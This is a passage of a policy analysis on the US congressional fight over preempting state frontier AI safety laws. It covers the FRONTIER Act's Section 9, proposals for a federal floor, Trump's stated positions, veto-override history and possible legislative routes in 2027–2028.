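| Floor or ceiling | A ceiling, so that one set of rules applies | A floor, so that states can go further |
| Subjects | Overriding state laws on all AI subjects | Overriding only laws on subjects with federal duties |
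| Development or use | No state rules on either | State rules on both |
| Expiry date | Permanent limits on states | Limits that expire while the federal duties continue |
| Savings clauses | A short list | A long list |

The June draft, the Great American AI Act, was a compromise on most of these choices. It would have barred states from regulating how companies develop models but let them regulate how people use models. Both the limits on states and the federal audit and transparency rules would have expired after three years, so each side would have had something to lose if Congress failed to renew the law.

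The draft still covered more than catastrophic risk. Trahan's office told Saxena that it would override a California law requiring developers to summarise their training data, and parts of another on marking AI-generated content. Supporters of those laws would have lost them in exchange for audits they had not asked for. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, also objected, opposing any limit on states' power to regulate AI. The leaders of the House Democrats' commission on AI, including Ted Lieu, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*).

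Some safety advocates liked everything in the draft except the preemption clause. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who writes on AI policy, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed. But he also judged that its sweeping limits on states made the draft, as written, worse than no law (Bullock 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*).

### Limits with nothing in return

Republican leaders first tried to limit state laws without offering federal safety rules. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied the moratorium to federal broadband money so that it could qualify for reconciliation.

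Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee objected to the moratorium because her state had a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed to cut the moratorium to five years and to exempt several kinds of state law, including laws on child safety and on people's names and likenesses. But an exempted law could not put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and companies could have used that phrase to challenge almost any of the exempted laws. Blackburn abandoned the compromise the next day and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in proposing to strike the whole moratorium. The Senate struck it on 1 July by 99–1, with only Thom Tillis voting no.

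Voting to strike the moratorium did not make those 99 senators supporters of a safety law. Even Cruz voted to strike it once he had lost. The others could agree that it was a bad idea without agreeing on anything else. Suppose 40 senators want federal safety duties, 35 want to leave AI to the states, and 25 would limit state laws only after Congress had protected children. A federal safety law would get only 40 votes, even though all 100 senators would vote against a moratorium.

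The policy writer Anton Leicht makes the same point about interest groups in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*. He notes that child safety groups and unions easily agreed to oppose a ten-year moratorium because it threatened everyone's favourite idea. He thinks getting them to support a specific rule on frontier models would be much harder, especially if they could have one on jobs or children instead.

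That autumn, House Republican leaders looked for another way to pass preemption. Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, describes reports from 17 November that they might attach it to the annual defence bill. Trump publicly backed the idea the next day, but Congress passed the defence bill without preemption.

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force whose only job would be to challenge state AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws would lose access to part of a $42.5 billion broadband programme. The order also asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

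An executive order can't repeal a state law, so this one relied on lawsuits and money. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argues in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) that the president has no authority to ban state AI regulation. EPIC made a similar objection when the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement in July 2026 that conflicting state AI laws might already be invalid.

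Broadband Breakfast reported that the administration's campaign had stalled in the courts by June. But a legal challenge may lead a state to change its law before a court rules. Colorado did so in May, after Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department challenged its AI law. EPIC complained that the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements. Illinois, by contrast, passed its frontier law, which includes outside audits, after the order. So companies can hope that federal pressure will weaken some state laws, but they can't count on it.

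The White House asked Congress for preemption again in March 2026. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* that its framework would spare state laws that apply to everyone, including laws protecting children and consumers, and that the White House opposed a new federal body to write AI rules. Blackburn was already leading a bill that combined preemption with protections for children, creators and conservative speech. This combination should worry advocates of frontier safety, because Congress could give the industry a national standard in exchange for those protections and leave out catastrophic risk.

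### What Section 9 would override

The bill that Obernolte introduced in July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would override fewer state laws than the June draft. Section 9(b) bars states and local governments from adopting or enforcing rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

1. Disclosure of how a developer assesses, tests for and manages catastrophic risks.
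2. Audits and other outside checks on that work.
3. Reports to government about safety incidents.

States could still apply general laws to AI companies, regulate businesses and people who use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own agencies. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as the clause's targets. But a court might read the word "new" in the clause as exempting duties that already existed when Congress acted.

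In exchange, safety advocates would get more than any state has enacted. A developer that had earned over $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the past three years would need a licensed verification organisation to keep assessing it. Unlike the auditors in Illinois, these verifiers would also judge whether the developer's safety plan was good enough, based on whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. State attorneys general could choose to receive the reports and sue over violations.

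Several details of the bill favour developers. Section 9 has no expiry date. The three-year limit was in the June draft, but people still attribute it to the FRONTIER Act, as *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) does. Section 9 also protects anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, but the federal duties apply only to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company below that threshold would have no federal duties under the bill, and states couldn't impose their own rules on it on the three subjects.

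The gap could widen because a Commerce Department official could raise the computing threshold by regulation but not lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, neither the official nor the states could bring those models under the disclosure, audit and reporting rules, so Congress would have to amend the law.

The timing is also a problem. Developers would have at least a year after enactment to publish their safety plans and hire auditors, but Section 9 does not delay the limits on states. California could lose the power to enforce its requirement for safety plans months before the federal one began. Sponsors could fix this fairly easily by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal duty starts.

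### Two proposals for a floor

On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a new version. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the new version would turn Section 9(b) into "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws that protect people better than the federal one. She had not published the full text by 29 November.

The same day, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reports, greater transparency, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models. Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling". Beyer says the sponsors are still seeking advice on the text and working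 with the committees that would handle it.

| Proposal | What states could no longer do | Could a state require stricter audits of frontier developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Regulate how companies develop models, for three years | No |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Put new duties on developers in three areas | No |
| Trahan's revision, November | Set weaker rules than the federal ones | Yes |
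| SAFE AI Act outline, November | Go below the federal minimum | Yes |

Sponsors would lose some industry support with a floor, but they might win over Republicans who care about states' authority. Maloy, for example, says the bill would leave room for Utah to set its own safeguards. The White House opposed a Republican's frontier safety bill there in February. One House member's view is weak evidence that four Republican senators would agree, but it does show that Democrats aren't the only ones who want a floor.

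Under a federal floor, someone would also have to decide which state laws are stricter. Suppose federal law required developers to report all serious incidents within three days, and a state required reports within one day but only when someone was hurt. The state's deadline would be shorter, but its rule would cover fewer incidents. If the federal law did not specify how to compare the two rules, companies and states would have to resolve the question in court.

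### How much is one rule worth?

In November 2025, the chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that, or 94%, was extra tax revenue he expected from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, and it covers state AI laws in general, so Congress can't use it to determine what Section 9 would be worth.

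CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. Its chief executive, Matt Schruers, said at a panel on 1 December that some states require companies to check users' ages, while others restrict the personal information needed to do so. He argued that conflicts like this between state laws are especially expensive for small businesses.

These are real problems, but they have little to do with frontier safety. The three state frontier laws are already much alike, so frontier developers would probably benefit from uniformity mostly by avoiding future state laws. Schruers said at the same panel that preemption "for its own sake" was not the objective, and that companies wanted a harmonised national approach. That leaves some room to bargain over how a federal law achieves harmonisation. Still, CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising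 the FRONTIER Act in July, even though that version contained a ceiling on state laws.

Butler told the panel that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them in federal law. Courts already set aside state rules that directly conflict with federal ones, and he thought that would be enough to settle the remaining clashes. But two laws can require different reports without directly conflicting, because a company can file both, so his approach would still leave some duplication.

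State legislators worry about losing the power to respond to new dangers. In June, 203 of them from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze in the Great American AI Act. They predicted that the industry would "weaponize" the freeze in court, Broadband Breakfast reports. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's frontier bill, signed the letter. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said at the December panel.

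Even so, Fiefia wants the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and states to keep control of children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. The nation's governors proposed a similar division on 22 November. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* describes it as a bipartisan agreement that the federal government should oversee risks of national and international scope while states govern how people use AI. Section 9 divides authority in nearly the same way, so its narrow limits on state laws might meet less resistance from states than the moratorium did. But Fiefia plans to reintroduce his own frontier bill next session, and Section 9 would override its main requirements. He may be willing to leave catastrophic risk to the federal government only after Congress has dealt with it.

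### The case for a deal before the midterms

A few months after the moratorium vote, Leicht responded to a proposal by Dean Ball, a policy writer who had advised the Trump White House. As Leicht describes it, the proposal would have put the requirements of California's SB 53 into federal law in return for limits on state AI laws.

Leicht agreed with the idea but thought Ball was offering too little. California had already enacted SB 53, and safety advocates did not think the law was in much danger, so the deal would lose them allies in exchange for something they mostly had. Leicht wanted at least light testing of models before release or basic regulation of developers as companies. The safety rules would be narrow and strong, and the limits on states would also cover some other subjects where differing state laws seemed likely to be burdensome.

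He argued that both camps should settle soon because both were about to lose influence. As voters paid more attention to AI, they would worry about jobs and children, and politicians would write laws about those subjects. The industry's allies would find it harder to stop regulation. Safety advocates would belong to a popular coalition, but its other members would have no reason to fight for rules on frontier models and would drop those rules if they got in the way. He recommended starting talks in private, because either side would anger its allies if it offered a compromise and the talks failed.

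Events since then have supported only part of Leicht's argument. Voters have cared more about data centres and the cost of living than about catastrophe. But frontier safety is still on the agenda, and the proposals in Congress have become stricter since the AI break-ins of 2026. Leicht also feared that industry money would scare members of Congress away from safety groups, yet the main super PAC on the safety side outspent its rival. Advocates who refused to settle in 2025 now have better offers on paper, but none has become law.

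The plan's main weakness was that groups working on jobs, privacy or children would have lost state laws in exchange for frontier safety rules they had not asked for. Leicht suggested that Congress could address some of their concerns in separate bills, but after the moratorium fight, those groups would have had little reason to trust a promise to do so.

### When is a deal possible?

Some invented numbers show how the odds of a deal change. Score the strictness of safety duties from 0 to 10. Advocates will accept a federal ceiling only if its duties are at least as strict as those they expect without a deal. Developers will accept whatever strictness they expect anyway, plus a bit more to avoid the cost of following several sets of rules. A deal is possible if the federal duties, f, satisfy:

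A ≤ f ≤ D + c

A is the strictness advocates expect without a deal, D is the strictness developers expect, and c is the burden of several sets of rules, measured on the same scale.

| Situation | A | D | c | Federal duties both sides would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state law | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 only |
| Three similar state laws | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 to 4 |
| A new, stricter state law | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 to 6 |
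| An election, after which both sides expect stricter rules | 6 | 6 | 2 | 6 to 8 |
| An election, after which only advocates expect stricter rules | 7 | 4 | 2 | None |

The 2025 moratorium offered advocates a 0, which is below the minimum they would accept in every row. A new state law that copies an old one adds paperwork, so developers become willing to concede more for a single federal rule. A stricter state law has the same effect but also raises the minimum advocates will accept. State legislators who keep passing laws may therefore be making a federal bargain more likely, even if they oppose one.

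If an election makes both sides expect stricter rules, developers would have to concede more on safety rules to get limits on state laws, but a deal would still be possible. A deal is at risk if the two sides draw different conclusions from the result. After November 2026, advocates could expect a strong law because of the Democratic majorities, while developers could expect nothing new from Congress because of the president's veto. Both could then decide to wait.

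With a federal floor, developers would still have to follow several sets of rules, so on these numbers they would have no reason to support federal duties stricter than the ones they already expect. Butler would answer that a strong enough federal law leaves states with little to add, which would reduce the duplication without a ceiling. That may be true, but companies would still face the risk that states go further.

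The model also assumes that only advocates and developers have to agree to the deal. Members of Congress have to approve it too, and many represent states with laws to protect.

### The privacy bill of 2022

Congress came close to the same kind of trade on data privacy. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act would have given people national rights over their personal data, including a limited right to sue companies, and would have overridden most state privacy laws. Frank Pallone, a Democrat, negotiated it with the Republicans Cathy McMorris Rodgers and Roger Wicker. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 53–2 in July 2022.

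Both votes against the bill came from California Democrats. Their state had its own privacy law, which voters had strengthened in 2020, and an agency to enforce it. The sponsors had offered concessions, including keeping a list of state laws in force and letting California's agency help enforce the federal act. The agency still opposed the bill, partly because it would prevent the state from adopting stronger privacy protections than the federal ones.

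On 1 September Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker and a Californian, said the bill did not guarantee the same essential protections as her state's law. The bill never reached the House floor. Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, also opposed it because she thought its enforcement was too weak, so it might have failed even with Pelosi's support. Cantwell and McMorris Rodgers proposed a new privacy bill in 2024, but the House committee cancelled its vote after Republican leaders objected.

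An AI deal could avoid some of these problems. The FRONTIER Act is stricter than California's SB 53 in most respects, so California would give up less protection than it feared losing in 2022. But California, New York and Illinois would still give up the power to pass stronger laws later. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely Speaker, represents New York. Pallone, who accepted a ceiling on state privacy laws in 2022, is in line to chair the committee that holds the FRONTIER Act. Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee that would probably handle the bill, has already objected to overriding state AI laws with a weak federal standard.

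## Can a safety law pass if the president opposes it?

Donald Trump can probably stop any frontier AI safety law that he firmly opposes until his term ends in January 2029. But he has not rejected every new duty on AI companies, and Republicans in Congress have occasionally forced him to give in. A law would have the best chance if it required things he has already endorsed, or if sponsors attached it to a bill he needed.

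### What Trump has said

The fullest statement of Trump's position is the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a set of recommendations to Congress from March. Under it, AI services that minors are likely to use would have to check users' ages and reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm. For frontier models, the White House asked only that national security agencies have the expertise to understand them and plan for any dangers. The agencies might consult developers, but developers would have no safety duties.

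The framework also opposes any new federal body to write AI rules and would bar states from regulating AI development. Bernie Sanders's bill clearly conflicts with it because the bill depends on a new agency. The FRONTIER Act is a less clear case. WLRN reports that it would create an under secretary for AI security, but within the existing Commerce Department. Lori Trahan's plan to let states keep stricter laws is a more obvious conflict.

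In June Trump signed an executive order on voluntary reviews of new models, the White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*. It asks developers for a month of access before release, down from 90 days in a draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The consultant Craig McDonogh says in PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* that Trump had planned to sign the 90-day version but delayed after objections from industry, including from his former AI adviser David Sacks. If that account is right, Trump can accept government testing but is sensitive to how long it delays companies.

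His public comments became harsher in September, after the heads of several AI companies called for slower development. On 14 September he asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Two weeks later, he and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes four layers of checks:

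1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and that keep them from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it doesn't set up a common auditor or a single way of testing models, so companies have a lot of freedom in how they carry it out. The accord leaves open the possibility that its measures will become law. Yeni Safak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports that the signatories promised to adopt the measures whether or not they become compulsory.

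Trump has since signed one law that puts a new burden on the AI industry. Under the energy bill that Congress passed on 1 December, regulators must require new data centres to pay for the extra electricity they need or build their own supply. AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects* says he praised the bill as bipartisan and thanked its Democratic sponsors by name. The March framework had included requests for both faster permits and protection for household electricity bills.

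The energy law limits Trump's own administration. Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026) explains that the law makes it harder for the government to revoke permits that earlier administrations approved. This was a real concession for Trump, who has tried to block offshore wind farms, but he accepted it to get a law he wanted.

This suggests that Trump objects most to new agencies, state rules on AI development, and anything that delays a model's release. He seems to object less to outside audits and board oversight, since he has already endorsed voluntary versions of both. None of this commits him to signing a frontier safety law.

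### How often vetoes fail

From George Washington to Joe Biden, presidents vetoed about 2,600 bills, and Congress overrode 112 of those vetoes. About 1,070 were pocket vetoes, in which the president leaves a bill unsigned after Congress has adjourned, so that Congress has no chance to override. Of the roughly 1,530 vetoes that Congress could have overridden, it overrode about 7%:

112 ÷ 1,530 ≈ 0.07

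Barack Obama, Donald Trump in his first term, and Joe Biden together vetoed 35 bills, and Congress overrode two of those vetoes. Both times, most members of the president's own party in each chamber voted to override.

The 7% figure doesn't measure the chance that Congress would override a veto of an AI bill. Leaders often drop bills that they expect the president to veto, and the figure omits those failures. It also omits bills that presidents disliked but signed because they expected an override.

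Two minor bills that Trump vetoed in December 2025, one on a Colorado water pipeline and the other on tribal land in Florida, may be a better guide to his current influence. Both had passed Congress without recorded opposition. In January 2026 the House failed to override either veto. The Colorado vote was closer, at 248–177, with 35 Republicans, about a sixth of those voting, in favor of overriding. That is close to the share of Republicans that Democrats would need for an AI bill in the new House, but in the new Senate they would need a quarter.

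### The Russia sanctions law of 2017

In Trump's first year as president, Congress passed a law that wrote existing sanctions on Russia into statute, added new ones, and gave lawmakers time to review any attempt to lift them. The House voted 419–3 and the Senate 98–2. Trump called the law "seriously flawed" but signed it on 2 August 2017, since Congress would almost certainly have overridden a veto.

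Most Republicans had favoured a hard line on Russia long before Trump ran for office, so they could vote yes without changing their views. American intelligence agencies had also concluded that Russia interfered in the 2016 election, and many members of both parties suspected that Trump would lift the sanctions if they left the decision to him. The law's main targets were foreign. American energy companies objected to parts of the bill but sought amendments rather than trying to block it.

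Even so, Congress couldn't make the president enforce the law vigorously. In January 2018 the State Department said it did not yet need to penalise anyone for buying Russian weapons, because the threat of sanctions was already deterring sales. It first imposed such a penalty in September 2018, on a Chinese military agency.

### The defence act of 2021

Trump vetoed the 2021 defence authorisation bill on 23 December 2020, after losing the presidential election. He wanted Congress to use the bill to repeal Section 230, a law that protects internet companies from lawsuits over what their users post. He also opposed the bill's provisions to rename military bases that honoured Confederate officers and to limit troop withdrawals from Afghanistan and Germany.

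| Vote | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Final passage, December 2020 | 335–78 | 84–13 |
| Override, 28 December and 1 January | 322–87 | 81–13 |

In the House, 109 Republicans voted to override Trump's veto of the 2021 defence bill and 66 voted to uphold it. Republicans on the armed services committees had spent a year writing the bill, which raised soldiers' pay, and Congress had passed a defence bill every year for decades. Section 230, which Trump wanted the bill to repeal, had little to do with defence. Trump had less than a month left in office, although he could still damage Republicans in their next primaries.

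Seven Republican senators voted to uphold the veto, including Ted Cruz, Josh Hawley and John Kennedy, who have all since worked on AI bills. Their interest in AI safety therefore doesn't mean they would vote to override a veto. Without these three, Democrats would need eleven votes from the other 41 Republicans.

The 2021 defence act also included the Corporate Transparency Act, which had no close connection to the armed forces. It required millions of companies to tell the Treasury who owned them, to make money laundering harder. This is encouraging for sponsors who want to use a defence bill to put duties on AI developers, although Congress had considered ownership reporting for more than a decade and the House had already passed a version. Enforcement was again the problem, because Trump's Treasury exempted American companies from the reporting rule in March 2025.

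### Does AI give Republicans the same reasons?

Republicans broke with Trump over Russia sanctions in 2017 to defend a position they already held, and over a defense bill in 2020 to save legislation they had written. Neither reason applies to a frontier AI safety law. The party has no long-standing commitment to regulating AI, and the White House was willing to intervene even against a Republican's state bill in Utah. An AI safety law would also impose costs on American companies, whereas the Russia sanctions were aimed mainly at a foreign government.

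Republicans might have more reason to act if another AI incident led them to distrust the administration's handling of the danger, as many distrusted Trump on Russia. Trump's influence could also decline as 2028 approaches, because he can't run again. But most House Republicans will face primaries that year, where his endorsement could still matter.

Limits on selling advanced chips to China fit the earlier pattern better. Many Republicans already consider China a military threat, the limits are mainly meant to deny it technology, and Congress can add them to the annual defence bill.

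### Chips and the defence bill

By July 2026, lawmakers were trying to add three export control measures to the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). One of them, the AI OVERWATCH Act, had cleared the House Foreign Affairs Committee 42–2 in January (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). But the defence bill the House later passed had no comparable limits, so supporters had to get them into the final version that the two chambers negotiate.

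A similar effort failed in 2025. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed giving American buyers priority for advanced chips. Nvidia led a campaign against his measure with White House support, and negotiators removed it from that year's defence bill.

In November 2026 a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave supporters of chip limits a new opportunity. According to Lau and colleagues, he admitted an affair with a suspected Chinese spy and resigned, but Nvidia reinstated him after Trump lobbied its board. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding the three measures. Citing unnamed sources, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that this was the last approval the measures needed.

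Congress had not published the final text by 4 December. On Eastland's account, it would do the following:

- **AI OVERWATCH Act.** Block sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell line for at least 18 months, and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries. Lau and colleagues had described an earlier revision as a permanent ban.
- **Chip Security Act.** Have the Commerce Department require location tracking or stock monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.
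- **MATCH Act.** Restrict more of the equipment that China uses to make chips. Companies such as the Dutch manufacturer ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines, a concession from an earlier plan to ban such work.

The policy researcher Darrell West argues in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump would have to sign a defence bill with limits on chip sales because he wants more military spending and money for the war in Iran. That is probably true this year, but it isn't a general rule, since Trump vetoed the defence bill for 2021.

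Trump may not want to veto the limits on chip sales to China. He has repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwell chips, and the limits would not cover the older H200 chips that his administration has allowed Nvidia to sell there. If the limits become law, they will show that Congress can overcome Nvidia's lobbying, but they will be weaker evidence that Republicans will defy him.

### Why safety rules are harder to attach

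Export limits can build on an existing licensing system. The Commerce Department has long required licences for some chip exports, and in November it extended the requirement to many data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. To tighten the controls further, Congress mostly has to change which products need a licence and when the department must refuse one.

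A frontier safety law would need more administrative rules. It would have to establish who licenses auditors, decides which incidents count as serious, protects company secrets and hears appeals. Those rules would take many pages, and several committees could claim jurisdiction over them. Scott's role in the chip negotiations shows how much influence one committee chair can have even after party leaders agree.

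The chip limits also affect Nvidia's revenue less than they once would have, because the company has told investors not to expect revenue from China. Some of the other costs would fall on Dutch and Japanese companies, which have less influence in Congress. A frontier safety law, by contrast, would affect the main business of several large American companies. A dispute over state laws could also hold up the entire defence bill.

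Narrower requirements would be easier to attach to a defence bill. Congress could require developers to report AI break-ins that affect national security, protect their models from foreign theft, or let the government test any model that the Pentagon buys. Each has a direct link to defence. But these requirements would leave out many of the duties in the FRONTIER Act, and a rule for Pentagon suppliers would not apply to developers without military contracts.

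### Routes in 2027 and 2028

The table compares four ways to use the next two years. The Republican numbers assume that no Democrat defects.

| Route | Who has to agree | An early sign that it is working |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow law | Four Republican senators and Trump | The White House offers changes to a specific text |
| A rider on the defence bill | Committee chairs, party leaders, four Republican senators and probably Trump | Safety duties appear in a committee's version by summer |
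| An override | Eleven Republican senators and 30 Republican House members | That many Republicans promise publicly to override |
| A bill for the 2028 campaign | A House majority, plus four Republican senators to get it to Trump's desk | Presidential candidates in both parties endorse it |

A narrow law seems the most promising way to get binding duties before 2029. Sponsors could start with the September accord and require each large developer to hire an outside auditor and set up a board committee. The companies have already promised both, so they would struggle to explain why a legal duty was too expensive. The law would at least have to define who qualifies as an auditor and set consequences for ignoring the findings to improve on the accord.

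Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told AP that Democrats could also match their proposals to the March framework, although he doubted that the result would satisfy their voters. Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, views the compromise more favourably. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, he sees the veto as an opportunity to pass light rules that deal with the main concerns without slowing innovation.

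The framework's demand for limits on state laws is the biggest obstacle to that bargain. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* says such limits are now far less likely, because most Democratic proposals set minimum federal standards that states can exceed. Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable standards and independent audits before release. Trump might accept audits, but making companies wait for them could revive the objection that apparently led to a shorter review period in his June order.

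Even a very narrow bill can fail without enough preparation. In September the Senate blocked Kennedy's kill-switch bill, according to *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026). Kennedy had planned to use unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, so the result doesn't show that most senators opposed the idea.

Congress and the president can keep bargaining after a veto. In June 1989 George H. W. Bush vetoed a bill to raise the minimum wage to $4.55 an hour, and the House failed to override him. Five months later he signed an increase to $4.25. If Trump vetoes an AI bill over a particular clause, sponsors could remove that clause and try again, provided he says what he would accept.

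Congress will write two more defence bills before Trump leaves office, in 2027 and 2028. Sponsors of a safety rider should try to get it into a committee's version early, because lawmakers would then have to choose to remove it. The chip measures show that late additions are possible, but only if every committee chair with jurisdiction agrees. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies* (2026) points out that Congress also controls agencies' budgets. Democrats could use spending bills to bargain with Trump or to pay for more government testing, although funding alone would not impose a duty on developers.

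A veto override looks unlikely at present. The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, formed in the House in November, could help identify possible Republican votes. Lau and colleagues list three co-chairs, Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran, but according to an AP report carried by WFTV, three Democrats announced the caucus. Moran and Beyer have each worked on AI safety bills with members of the other party.

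Counting Republicans who join the caucus would exaggerate support for an override, because members can join to learn about AI, or to show voters they are concerned, without agreeing to any bill. Passage votes can also exaggerate support. The Colorado pipeline bill had no recorded opponents when it passed, but most House Republicans then voted to uphold Trump's veto. A public promise to override a veto from 30 House Republicans and 11 senators would be much better evidence, and might persuade Trump to sign, as the lopsided votes did in 2017.

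Democrats could also pass a strong bill through the House, accept that Senate Republicans or Trump would stop it, and campaign on the issue in 2028. They have begun to prepare their case. According to National Law Review, senior House Democrats have asked five AI companies to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. Starting in January, committee chairs will also be able to demand documents.

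The Family and Medical Leave Act is a good precedent for a bill that became law only after a new president took office. George H. W. Bush vetoed versions in 1990 and 1992 that would have given many workers unpaid leave to care for a new baby or a sick relative. In 1992 the Senate voted 68–31 to override him, but the House vote of 258–169 fell short of the required two-thirds. Bill Clinton beat Bush that November and signed the act on 5 February 1993, about two weeks after taking office.

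Waiting for a new president would be riskier for AI safety than it was for family leave, because AI models are changing much faster and no federal safety duties would apply in the meantime. If Democrats campaigned against Republicans on AI safety, they could also lose the few Republican senators they would still need for cloture in 2029. The family leave law that Clinton signed in 1993 had Republican supporters throughout, and 16 Republican senators voted for it that year.
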